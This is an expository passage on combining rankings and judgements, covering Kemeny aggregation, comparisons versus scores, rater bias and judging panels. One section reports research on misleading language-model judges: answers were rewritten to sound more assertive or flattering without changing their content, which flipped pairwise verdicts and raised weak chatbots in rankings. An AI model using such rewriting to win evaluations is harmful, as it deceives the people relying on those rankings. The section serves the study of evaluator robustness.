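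But the first option in the most likely ranking need not be the option most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option. The 20-voter election from the previous section shows why. The Kemeny ranking is C, B, A, which agrees with 39 pairwise votes, but the other ranking with C first agrees with only 27. The two rankings with B first agree with 37 and 33. If we write $r = p/(1-p)$ and consider all rankings equally likely beforehand, the chances that C and B are best are in the ratio

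$$r^{39} + r^{27} \;:\; r^{37} + r^{33}.$$

If voters are right about each pair less than about 53.5 percent of the time, B, which wins under Borda and convergence voting, is more likely to be best. Above that, C is more likely, and at 60 percent it is nearly twice as likely as B. Whether to trust the Kemeny winner or the Borda winner therefore depends on how accurate we think the voters are.

### Why the Kemeny ranking can be hard to find

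Six options have 720 possible rankings, which a computer can check almost instantly, but 20 options have more than two billion billion. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. With two voters the problem is easy, because either ballot is a Kemeny ranking. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that the problem is NP-hard with four voters, and asked whether it is also NP-hard with three.

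In *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, Peters (2026) answered the question after 25 years with a proof that the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found. Peters then simplified the proof and checked it with the proof assistant Lean. It starts from the known hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each point becomes six blocks of candidates whose majorities form cycles. Only two orders of the six blocks overrule as few as three of these majorities, and each stands for one of the two groups. Each link becomes two more candidates, which add less disagreement to the ranking if the link's ends are in different groups, so finding the best ranking also finds the best division.

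Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, independently proved the same result and showed that the difficulty disappears when, for every pair, more than two thirds of voters prefer the same option. The majorities then can't form a cycle. A voter with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so the three can't all have more than two thirds support. The majority order is therefore the only Kemeny ranking.

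For other cases, there are several practical approximations. Endriss and Grandi, in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voter*, suggest choosing the ballot with the smallest total distance to the others. They proved that the chosen ballot's total is always less than twice the minimum, unless the minimum is zero. In the 21-voter profile, the method finds the Kemeny ranking because six voters submitted it. The guarantee is weak, though, because twice the minimum there would be 82 disagreements, while a ranking chosen at random would average 63.

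Another approach is to minimise the Cook–Seiford distance, because the distance added by putting an option in a given place doesn't depend on where the others go. Between rankings without ties, this distance is at least the number of reversed pairs and at most twice that number, so this method's result also has at most twice the minimum number of disagreements. For the 21 voters, it gives the ranking B, C, D, A, which has 42 disagreements, one more than the minimum. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* also mentions a method that can get as close to the minimum as desired, though greater accuracy takes more computing time.

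Finding a consensus ranking may be easier with real ballots than in the worst case. When ballots follow the Mallows model, options rarely end up far from their true positions, and *Sorting from Noisy Information* uses this to find the most likely ranking efficiently.

### The axioms that single out the median

In 1978 Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that only the Kemeny rule treats all options alike, follows the majorities whenever they form a consistent ranking, and satisfies reinforcement for whole rankings. It doesn't satisfy reinforcement for winners, because two groups can agree on who comes first while disagreeing about the rest. Lederer and colleagues kept the equal treatment and reinforcement conditions, added a continuity condition, and replaced the majority condition with the requirement that two conflicting rankings have influence in proportion to their weights. Only the mean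 rule meets these conditions. Choosing between Kemeny's two rules therefore largely means choosing between majority rule and proportional influence.

Young later replaced the majority condition with local independence, a weaker form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that options in neighbouring places in the consensus keep their order when all the others are removed. The Kemeny rule is again the only rule that satisfies this condition together with equal treatment of voters and options, reinforcement, and respect for unanimous preferences. It satisfies local independence because, if a group of neighbouring options had a better internal order, rearranging them would reduce the total distance without changing the order of any other pair.

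In Young's example with 100 voters, Borda ranks six options C, A, B, D, E, F. If the last three withdraw, it reverses the order of the others to B, A, C. The Kemeny rule ranks those three A, B, C in both cases. Convergence voting can also reorder the remaining options after a withdrawal. In the 20-voter election, it ranks B first and C second, but they change places if A withdraws.

Local independence doesn't guarantee that two options will keep their order when an option ranked between them is removed. In the 60-voter cycle, the Kemeny ranking is B, C, A. If C withdraws, A moves ahead of B, because voters prefer A to B by 33 to 27.

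Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, extend the median rule to any set of connected yes-or-no questions. Their main condition rejects a result if some other consistent result agrees with at least as many majorities of every size, and with more of some size. Applied to several separate decisions at once and combined with continuity, this condition leaves only rules that give each majority a value that rises with its size and then maximise the total. Reinforcement makes this value proportional to the margin. Without it, a rule could, for example, use the squares of the margins and overrule three majorities with margins of 10 to uphold one with a margin of 24. The median rule would overrule the larger majority instead, because 24 is less than the other three margins' total of 30.

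Nehring and Pivato find reinforcement convincing when the goal is a compromise, since a result that demands the least from each of two groups should also demand the least from both together. They find it less obvious when the votes are evidence. If one group is unanimous on a question and the other is almost evenly split, the combined votes are different evidence from either group's votes alone and might reasonably support a different conclusion.

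## Are comparisons less biased than scores and averages?

The word "bias" covers four problems here. Raters may use the same scale differently, so one person's 7 is another's 4. A calculation may give results that are wrong on average. The raters, or the pairs they compare, may be unrepresentative. And raters may exaggerate on purpose. Asking for comparisons instead of scores removes most of the trouble with scales and limits how much anyone can exaggerate. It does little to correct prejudices that raters share, and it can magnify differences that don't matter.

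### Raters who use the scale differently

Suppose three people score two options from 0 to 10:

| | A | B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 6 | 5 | A |
| Rater 2 | 7 | 6 | A |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 10 | B |
| Average | 4.7 | 7.0 | |

Two of the three raters prefer A by one point each, but B has the higher average because Rater 3 uses almost the whole scale and scores B nine points above A. A comparison gives each rater one vote whatever the size of the gap, so A wins by 2 to 1. If Rater 3's gap is large only because they like extreme numbers, the comparison is a better guide than the average.

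But Rater 3 may mean it. Suppose A and B are restaurants, and Rater 3 is allergic to most of what A serves. The other two would hardly notice the difference, so B is the better choice for the group. If a point stands for the same amount of benefit to each person, B provides 21 points of benefit and A provides 14. Comparisons discard the information that shows this, which also affects AI systems trained on them. The table looks the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether to trust the average. We also have to know whether people's scales are comparable, as Sen's result in the first section requires.

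A common remedy is to subtract each person's average from their scores and divide by the spread. With two options, this makes Rater 3's nine-point gap count the same as a one-point gap, so A wins. The adjustment treats everyone as caring equally, without measuring how much each person cares.

Real scoring habits can also be too irregular for such a correction. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine a moderate reviewer whose scores of 0.2 and 0.3 mean the same as an extreme reviewer's 0.1 and 0.9. They also quote John Langford, programme chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful".

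Many researchers have concluded that only the order of a person's scores is usable. Wang and Shah proved that this goes too far. Suppose two reviewers each score one of two papers, and a coin toss decides who gets which. Nobody has compared the papers, so rankings provide no information and a guess is right half the time. Paper 1 is in fact better, and the reviewers would give these scores:

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
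|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Strict reviewer | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the lenient reviewer gets Paper 1, it wins by 0.9 to 0.2. If the lenient reviewer gets Paper 2, the worse paper wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Always choosing the higher score is therefore still right only half the time. But the gap is 0.7 when the higher score is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Wang and Shah use this by choosing the higher-scored paper with a probability that rises with the gap $x$, for example

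$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{x}{1+x}\right).$$

This rule picks Paper 1 with probability 71 percent in the first case and 36 percent in the second, or 53 percent on average. Such a rule beats guessing however the reviewers use the scale, as long as each reviewer would give a better paper a higher score. No rule without randomness can guarantee this advantage. The gain may be very small, though, and Wang and Shah limit their claim to careful work such as peer review. In quick online tasks, people's scores may not even match the order they would give if asked to compare the items.

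### Do people judge better when they compare?

If people compared two options by scoring each one in their heads, asking for the scores would always provide at least as much information. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 workers and randomly assigned them either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors, with a tie as half an error:

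| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
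| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed. In every task, comparing was faster and either more accurate or more consistent than scoring. Turning scores into comparisons is therefore not the same as asking for comparisons directly. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that treating them as the same assumes that scores and direct comparisons contain the same kind of error.

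A comparison shows which item has more of something but not how much more, so fewer errors per answer don't guarantee a better final estimate. Shah and colleagues therefore also combined the answers of five random workers at a time and measured the squared error of the resulting estimates. Comparisons had a much lower error than scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat lower error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Scores had a slightly lower error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), but this difference is far smaller than the variation between groups of workers. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks.

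In Shah and colleagues' mathematical model, the error from both comparisons and scores shrinks in proportion to the number of answers, so collecting more data doesn't change which method is better. They advise trying both on a few questions with known answers, then using their formulas to predict which will give the smaller final error. But the formulas are not precise enough for this, because their upper and lower limits for the error from comparisons differ by a factor of more than 400,000. It is safer to measure the final error directly in the trial.

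Even yes-or-no labels depend on a threshold that differs between people. For example, someone who labels online comments as toxic or acceptable has to decide how much toxicity is too much. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, simulated 100 raters judging 512 items. One method took the majority of three labels for each item. The other had raters compare random pairs and calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the winner of each contest takes points from the loser, and more points if the win was unexpected. The more the thresholds varied, the larger the advantage of comparisons. When the raters' perceptions of each item varied instead, the two methods were equally accurate for the same number of tasks, and comparisons were more accurate only when raters completed more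 tasks than they did for labelling.

This simulation favours comparisons in two ways. First, it counts an item as toxic if it is above average, which is what an Elo rating measures. Most real comments may be harmless, and comparisons alone can't reveal that, because they show which of two comments is worse but not whether either is bad. Second, the rival method reduces three labels to one, so some of the advantage may come from keeping more information, which averaging the labels would also do. Narimanzadeh and colleagues also ran a real test, with 1,640 comparisons of 41 Twitter conversations about climate change. They found that the number of comparisons needed grows only slightly faster than the number of items, but they didn't test whether comparisons give more accurate labels.

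Experts provide more recent evidence. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, recruited 51 lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers under instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate, so the researchers knew the intended order. For each task, a lawyer either compared three answers in pairs or scored each one against a detailed list of criteria:

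| | Comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average correlation of the combined ranking with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 min | 4.7 min |

The lawyers compared each pair of quality levels about 17 times in each task, which is enough for a moderate advantage in single judgements to produce an almost correct ranking.

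However, the better answers were usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that length was associated with about 66 percent of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better answers. If that share applies to the whole study, comparisons without the help of length would favour the better answer only about 56 percent of the time, hardly more often than the scores did. Yang and colleagues note that length may be part of quality in legal work, since covering exceptions takes space. The scoring also gave answers of different quality the same points in about three quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons, so the result is stronger evidence about these lists of criteria than about scoring in general.

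*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found that raters worked faster and agreed more when they compared how well captions fitted images than when they rated the fit directly. But people who share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, will also agree, so agreement doesn't prove accuracy.

### When comparing makes a judge worse

AI developers often replace human judges with language models, for which the evidence conflicts. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested identified the better legal answer more often by comparing answers than by scoring them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that comparing made models much easier to mislead. They recorded which of two chatbot answers a model preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without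 changing its content. The rewriting reversed the judge's preference in about 35 percent of cases when the judge compared the answers, but in about 9 percent when it scored each one separately from 1 to 7.

One possible reason is that the scores were too coarse to register small changes. When two answers were equally good, the models gave them the same score in 85 to 93 percent of cases, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of comparisons. But coarseness can't explain everything. In another test, one answer followed three formatting instructions and the other broke at least one of them. Making the faulty answer more assertive made comparisons much less accurate, especially when it broke only one or two instructions, while scores stayed about as accurate as before. All four judges were open models from 2024, so the percentages may differ for current systems.

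*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar problem with answers that are nearly equal. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave two sets of answers average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. They still picked winners when they compared the answers, and often picked a different one when they repeated the comparison. A tie option should help with such pairs. In Narimanzadeh and colleagues' simulation, letting raters call similar items equal made the results more accurate, until raters also called clearly different items equal. But the models in Tripathi and colleagues' tests had a tie option and rarely used it.

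A single model's comparisons can also contradict each other. Tripathi and colleagues found that two Llama 3 models preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 8 and 11 percent of cases. Replacing a third answer reversed the ranking of the other two in 7 to 17 percent of cases, depending on the model and the order of the answers. Cycles and violations of independence can therefore arise even with a single judge.

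One possible explanation for these findings is that comparing makes a judge more sensitive to every difference, relevant or not. This helps when a visible difference is correlated with quality, as length was in the lawyers' study, but does harm when someone adds the difference in order to win. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, those chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but much less in one based on scores.

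### Scores that are wrong on average

Statisticians call a method biased if its estimates, averaged over many repetitions, differ from the truth. Even if every comparison is honest and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, the usual way of fitting the model is biased in this sense. *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (Wang, Shah and Ravi, 2019) showed that this method underrates the best options and overrates the worst.

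Two options are enough to see why. Suppose A's true score is 1 and B's is −1, so A wins 88 percent of their comparisons. If the two scores must add up to zero, the best-fitting score for A is

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{A's wins}}{\text{A's losses}}.$$

If A wins all five comparisons, its estimated score is infinite, so the usual method limits scores to a range that contains the true ones. If A's true score and the upper limit are both 1, the estimate is 1 after five wins, 0.69 after four and 0.20 after three. It can be too low but never too high, and it averages 0.80 over all possible results.

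Wang and colleagues propose raising the limit above the largest true score, so that some estimates are too high and balance the ones that are too low. In this example, a limit of about 1.39 makes the average correct, while a limit of 2 overshoots, giving an average of 1.33. The choice of limit matters less with more data. With $d$ options and $k$ comparisons of each pair, the largest bias shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{dk}$ under the usual limit, but almost as fast as $1/(dk)$ under any higher fixed limit. Quadrupling the comparisons therefore at best halves the largest bias under the usual limit, but cuts it to roughly a quarter under a higher one. The typical size of the errors shrinks at the same rate with either limit.

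Wang and colleagues also simulated 25 options with true scores spread evenly from −1 to 1 and five comparisons of each pair. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 greatly reduced the largest bias. In practice nobody knows the true range, so they recommend a generous limit.

A's share of the wins is correct on average, so the bias comes from converting wins into scores. With two options, convergence voting avoids this bias by using the share itself as the score. Rating scales can also be biased. An option that deserves a 10 out of 10 may get a 9 by mistake but can't get an 11, so its average score is too low. In both cases the bias squeezes the scores together. That matters most when someone uses the scores as quantities, for example to decide how much better one option is than another.

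### Prejudices that raters share

A comparison cancels a rater's bias only if the bias affects both options equally. A strict rater who takes a point off every job candidate still ranks them in the same order. But suppose raters take a point off every woman. They still rank the women correctly against each other, but a woman who is half a point better than a man now loses to him. The pairwise matrix is the same as it would be if the women were less able, so no rule that uses only the matrix can correct the error.

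Majority voting can exaggerate a prejudice that raters share. Suppose half of all raters would call a certain comment toxic, but only 40 percent would if they saw a different profile photograph. The majority of three random raters would call the comment toxic 50 percent of the time with the first photograph and 35 percent with the second, so the difference grows from 10 points to 15. In a simulation by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, in which raters were biased against one feature, comparisons still reflected the bias but exaggerated it less than majority labels did.

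The choice of pairs can add to the problem. In *Fair Pairs*, Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2024) describe three ways the pairs can become unrepresentative. One group may appear too rarely. Popular items may attract more comparisons, as top search results do. And people may leave themselves out, as when students whose parents didn't go to college don't apply for a scholarship.

The same researchers tested these effects in a later version of the work, *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2026). They simulated two equally skilled groups, with raters who saw one as less skilled. Rank Centrality and two other standard methods all placed too few members of that group near the top. When successful candidates received more comparisons, the disadvantaged group's ranks also became less accurate, because fewer of its members were near the top. Choosing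 more of its members for comparison seemed to help two of the methods, but Rank Centrality achieved this by pushing them towards both ends of the ranking, and the benefit faded as comparisons accumulated.

A better remedy in the simulations was a version of PageRank that gives each group the same total score. It produced more accurate rankings than the standard methods, although it put slightly too many members of the disadvantaged group near the top. It requires data on who belongs to which group, and it assumes that the groups really are equal.

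A test on real data showed the risk of that remedy. Online workers had picked the older person in each of 250,249 pairs of face photographs. Ahnert and colleagues corrected the recorded ages and selected 2,403 women and 2,403 men with matching ages. All three standard methods still ranked the women as too young. But the bias was much smaller than in the simulations, and the modified PageRank overcorrected, so its ranking was less accurate than the others. Before this matching, the women in the photographs really were younger on average, so treating the groups as equal would have created a new bias.

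Asking for comparisons instead of scores does little to fix an unrepresentative panel of raters. If a group makes up half the population but four fifths of the raters, it has four fifths of the influence on both the average score and the pairwise matrix. Researchers can restore the balance by giving the group's members less weight, but only if they know which raters belong to it.

### Exaggerating on purpose

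Judges in sports and competitions sometimes favour one side deliberately. Osório (2016), in *Judgement and Ranking*, discusses evidence that diving judges at the 2000 Olympics gave higher scores to athletes from their own countries. The way a panel combines its scores determines how much such a judge can change the result.

Suppose five judges honestly give a dive 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The mean and the median are both 6. The judge who gave 8 wants the result to be as close to 8 as possible. Raising that score to 10 raises the mean to 6.4 but leaves the median at 6, because the middle judge's score hasn't changed. If the scale had no upper limit, the judge could raise the mean as far as they liked, since every five points added to one score raise the mean by one. On a scale from 0 to 10, one of five judges can shift the mean by at most two points.

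A judge who scored below the median can raise it, but only to the next score up. If the judge who gave 4 gives 10 instead, the median rises from 6 to 7. This judge can't raise it further, because two of the other four judges gave 7 or more and two gave 6 or less. Three of the five judges would have to be dishonest to push the median above all the honest scores.

The median gets this protection by ignoring most of what the judges report. Suppose five people score two restaurants:

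| | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First restaurant | 0, 0, 6, 6, 6 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Second restaurant | 5, 5, 5, 10, 10 | 7.0 | 5 |

The first restaurant has the higher median, although two people gave it the lowest possible score and nobody gave the second less than 5. If the scores are honest and comparable, the first is a bad choice. The median is also less precise when judges make honest errors. If those errors follow a bell curve, a large panel needs about 57 percent more judges for the median to be as accurate as the mean.

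Many competitions compromise by dropping the highest and lowest scores, but with five judges this discards two fifths of the information. Osório suggests keeping every score and giving less weight to those far from the mean. In the simplest version, a judge's weight is proportional to the total distance of the other judges' scores from the mean. The judge who gives 10 while the others give 4, 5, 6 and 7 then has 14 percent of the weight instead of 20:

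| Scores | Mean | Osório's average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 | 6.40 | 6.24 | 6 |
| 10, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 7.20 | 7.13 | 7 |

Osório reports that this kind of weighting corrects the national bias in the Olympic scores, but it can't distinguish a dishonest judge from an honest one who alone noticed a fault. With stronger penalties, raising a score can also lower the athlete's result, which can't happen with the mean or the median. In the extreme version, the method drops the score furthest from the mean and averages the rest. Given scores of 5, 6 and 6.9, it drops the 5 and the result is 6.45. If the third judge raises 6.9 to 7.1, it drops the 7.1 and the result falls to 5.5. Osório also suspects that the judges favoured some of these athletes because of their reputations. If most of a panel shares that tendency, the biased scores are the ones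 in the middle, and neither the median nor the weighting removes them.

With comparisons, a rater can't exaggerate the size of a preference. In the example with three raters, Rater 3 couldn't overturn A's 2-to-1 win with any vote. When there are only two options, a rater who wants one of them to win never gains by voting for the other. With three or more options, raters can still misreport their order, for example by ranking a strong rival lower than they think it deserves, and this can change the winner under Borda and convergence voting.

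## Should value judgements be aggregated like preferences?

A member of a prize jury may think one novel is the best on the shortlist but enjoy another more. Rabinowicz argues that preferring an option differs from judging it better, and that groups need different rules for combining preferences and value judgements, even when the ballots look identical. In *Aggregation of value judgments differs from aggregation of preferences* (2016), he argues, as he first did in 2011, that choosing the ranking closest to everyone's is a good way to combine value judgements but a bad way to combine preferences.

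He contrasts popular elections, which combine what people want, with committees, which combine opinions about a question that every member has to answer. He admits that this is a simplification, since a committee member may vote out of self-interest and a voter in a referendum may vote for what they think is best for society.

### What does a tie on a ballot mean?

Suppose three of ten people rank A above B, and the other seven rank them equally. If the ballots express preferences, choosing A pleases three people and frustrates nobody. The Pareto condition, which requires the group to rank A above B here, therefore seems reasonable. Rabinowicz adds a related principle, Indifference, which says that the result should stay the same if people who rank all the options equally leave the vote.

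If the ballots express value judgements, the seven judge A and B to be equal, and a group ranking with A on top contradicts them. Rabinowicz argues that a judgement of equality deserves as much weight as any other, so the group should follow the large majority and call the options equal. Doing so violates the Pareto condition. It also violates Indifference, because without the seven, the remaining three people all judge A to be better.

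The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that the Pareto condition is doubtful even for preferences. A group that prefers A should be willing to give something up to get it, but he questioned why it should do so when most of its members don't care. Rabinowicz replies that the sacrifice should be small because few people benefit. If A is worth 10 euros to each of three members in a group of ten and nothing to the others, the group has a reason to pay up to 30 euros for it, or 3 euros each.

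### Why the closest ranking can violate the Pareto condition

Rabinowicz proved that, with two options, every rule that picks the ranking with the smallest average distance to the ballots violates the Pareto condition in such cases. Let $k$ be the distance between ranking A above B and ranking them equally. If $m$ of $n$ people rank A above B and the rest rank them equally, the average distances are:

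$$\text{A above B: } \frac{(n-m)k}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{A and B equal: } \frac{mk}{n}$$

The tie is closer whenever $m$ is less than half of $n$. The proof uses only the facts that a distance is symmetric and that it is zero between identical rankings and positive between different ones. It also works for squared distances, since $k^2$ replaces $k$.

A third option can change the result. Rabinowicz gives this example:

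| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 2 | C, then A and B tied |
| 3 | A and B tied, then C |

Two of the three people judge A and B equal, and the third ranks A above B. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking A, C, B, whose average distance from the ballots is 2, because every ranking that ties A and B has an average distance of at least 7/3. Two people rank A above C and two rank C above B, so a ranking that follows both majorities must put A above B. Tying A and B reduces the total distance on that pair by 1 but adds at least 2 on the other pairs. Under the Cook–Seiford distance, which compares positions, A, C, B shares first place with three other rankings, including a tie between all three options.

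Rabinowicz calls this a marginal point, but it weakens his case for using distance-based rules on value judgements, because the Kemeny rule here overrules a two-to-one judgement that A and B are equal. It doesn't affect his proof that such rules can violate the Pareto condition.

### Ten people under three rules

The original ten-person case shows how much depends on the treatment of ties. The following results are calculated from the rules' definitions and don't appear in Rabinowicz's work or in that of Bana and colleagues:

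| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Kemeny | A and B tie |
| Convergence voting | A 100%, B 0% |
| Convergence voting, with each tie as half a vote for each option | A 65%, B 35% |

Under the Kemeny rule, the tie wins because its total distance from the ballots is 3, compared with 7 for A above B. Under convergence voting, three people move support from B to A and nobody moves any back, so A ends up with 100 percent. This would be true even if seven million people had ranked A and B equal instead of seven, because their ballots don't affect the scores. If each tied ballot instead counts as half a vote for A and half for B, A has 6.5 votes to B's 3.5. The balance equation is then 3.5a = 6.5b, which gives A 65 percent.

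Convergence voting without half votes therefore suits preferences. It always satisfies Indifference, because people who rank all the options equally add no weight to any arrow. It also satisfies the Pareto condition, except that it can tie two options that both score zero. The earlier argument about unanimous preferences still applies, since anyone who ranks B above C and A at least as high as B also ranks A above C.

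With half votes, the seven can reduce A's lead but never remove it, because A stays ahead as long as one person ranks it higher and nobody ranks B higher, however many people judge the options equal. Half votes are therefore useful for dividing a budget in proportion to support, but they can't produce the verdict that Rabinowicz wants. They also fail to distinguish judgements that the options are equal from disagreement about which is better. If six of 20 people judge A better and 14 judge the options equal, the result is 13 to 7, the same as if 13 people judge A better and seven judge B better. The Kemeny rule gives a tie in the first case and ranks A above B in the second.

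The 65 percent is also an average. If ranking A above B gives A 1 point and B 0, and a tie gives each half a point, A's mean score is 0.65. Like any mean, it minimises a squared distance, but it still puts A ahead. Rabinowicz's proof doesn't cover this average because he requires the outcome to be a ranking, which would either exaggerate or drop a difference as small as 0.65 to 0.35.

Counting equal judgements in full also has a drawback. With two options, the Kemeny rule ranks A above B only if more than half of all the voters do. Suppose 49 people judge A better, 49 judge B better and one judges them equal. A tie has a total distance of 98 from these judgements and either strict ranking has a total of 99, so the rule ranks the options equal. This is a sensible compromise, but a strange statement of what the group believes, because 98 of its 99 members think the options differ.

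Some people may leave two options unranked because they haven't reached a judgement. Rabinowicz notes that this is different from judging them equal, and suggests a way to extend the Kemeny distance to incomplete rankings, in which a missing judgement is 1 away from either strict ranking and 2 away from a tie. If the seven had no view, ranking A above B would have a total distance of 7 and a tie would have a total of 17, so the closest complete ranking would put A first. A ballot for value judgements therefore needs separate boxes for "equal" and "no opinion".

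### When the Pareto condition suits value judgements

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius persuaded Rabinowicz that the Pareto condition can apply to value judgements if the group has to pick one best option instead of ranking them all. In the ten-person case, all ten people accept that A is at least as good as B, but only seven accept that B is at least as good as A. A committee with one prize can therefore judge A and B equally good and still give the prize to A, since anyone who thinks the two are equally good can accept either as the winner.

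The condition is also more convincing when the inputs are different aspects of value. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend the principle that one thing is better overall if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all others. Suppose the inputs are scores for job candidates A and B on ten skills. If A is better at three skills and equal at the other seven, A is clearly the better candidate, but the Kemeny rule would rank them equally.

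Many committees divide the work, with one member assessing cost and another assessing safety. A member who reports that options A and B tie on cost hasn't denied that A is better overall, so the group has no reason to let that tie cancel another member's judgement that A is safer. This doesn't refute Rabinowicz, whose voters all judge the options as a whole. But before choosing an aggregation rule, a committee needs to know whether its members are judging the options as a whole or on separate criteria.

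### Does the jury theorem work for rankings?

If value judgements can be correct, a group also has a reason to prefer the rule most likely to give the correct result. Condorcet used his jury theorem to defend pairwise majority voting on value rankings on this ground. His argument assumed that voters are equally reliable and independent. Rabinowicz points out that Condorcet also assumed that nobody submits a tie, and that a voter who is right about one pair is no more or less likely to be right about another.

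Judging pairs independently can produce a cycle, which the Mallows model rules out. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) describes an equivalent model, in which the voter starts again whenever a cycle appears. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each pairwise judgement is correct with probability 60 percent. The chance that one voter submits exactly the true ranking is then

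$$\frac{0.6^3}{1 - 0.24} = 28 \text{ percent},$$

where 0.24 is the probability of a cycle. A random guess would be right 17 percent of the time. After cycles are removed, the voter ranks A above B with probability 60 percent, B above C with 60 percent, and A above C with 66 percent. All three figures are above one half, so with enough independent voters, all three majorities are almost certain to be right. With 101 voters, the probability is at least 95 percent. The Kemeny ranking is then the true one.

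In 2001, Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the jury theorem in another way, proving that if each voter is more likely to choose the correct answer than any other single answer, the most common answer becomes almost certain to be correct as the group grows. We can apply this to rankings by treating each possible ranking as a separate answer, but that ignores how similar the rankings are. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and three voters each swap one adjacent pair. They submit B, A, C, D; A, C, B, D; and A, B, D, C. No ranking is more common than another, but the Kemeny rule finds the true order, which nobody submitted, because at least two of the three voters are right about each pair.

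Rabinowicz gives another example of this kind, in which half the voters rank four options A, B, C, D and the other half rank them in reverse. Every ranking is equally close to these ballots, because on any pair a strict preference is at distance 2 from half the voters and 0 from the rest, while a tie is at distance 1 from everyone. His statement that the Kemeny rule selects only the four-way tie is therefore incorrect.

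### Ties and the distance from the truth

Rabinowicz considers Condorcet's ban on ties unjustified, since two options may really be equally good. He asks whether distance-based rules would still find the truth if ties were allowed, and tentatively suggests two requirements for competent voters. They should choose the true ranking more often than a random guess would, and the closer a false ranking is to the true one, the more likely they should be to choose it.

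These requirements aren't enough for the Kemeny rule, even with two options. Suppose A is better than B, and each voter has a 48 percent chance of judging A better, a 42 percent chance of judging them equal and a 10 percent chance of judging B better. Both requirements hold, because each voter is more likely to be right than a random guess among the three possible rankings (33 percent), and the more distant error is less likely than the closer one. But the Kemeny rule ranks A above B only if more than half the voters do. As the group grows, the rule becomes almost certain to wrongly produce a tie, while the most common answer becomes almost certain to be right.

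Rabinowicz also proposes judging a rule by its expected distance from the truth, so that a small error counts for less than a large one. The Kemeny rule does badly by this measure too, because its tie is at a distance of 1 from the true ranking, while a single voter's ranking is on average 0.62 away (0.42 × 1 + 0.10 × 2). Asking more people therefore makes the result worse. Voters would have to recognise a real difference more than half the time to avoid this.

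The two goals can also favour different rankings. Suppose the evidence gives A, B, C a 40 percent chance of being the true order, and gives B, C, A and C, B, A 30 percent each. The most probable ranking is A, B, C, but on average it puts 1.5 pairs in the wrong order. The ranking B, C, A averages 1.1, because B and C are each probably better than A, and B is probably better than C. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), which grades employers on discrimination, uses the second goal. The most detailed version of its grades minimises the expected Kemeny distance from the true ranking. In effect, it applies the Kemeny rule to the probability that one employer ranks above another, instead of to votes.

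The same reasoning complicates the ten-person case. If seven people see no difference and three see that A is better, the three may simply be more perceptive. Suppose that when two options really are equal, each person says so 70 percent of the time and otherwise picks a side at random. How strongly the ten answers support equality depends on how often people notice a real difference:

| If A really is better, each person answers | The ten answers are more probable if |
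|---|---|
| A 40%, equal 55%, B 5% | A is better (3.5 times) |
| A 70%, equal 25%, B 5% | A and B are equal (13 times) |

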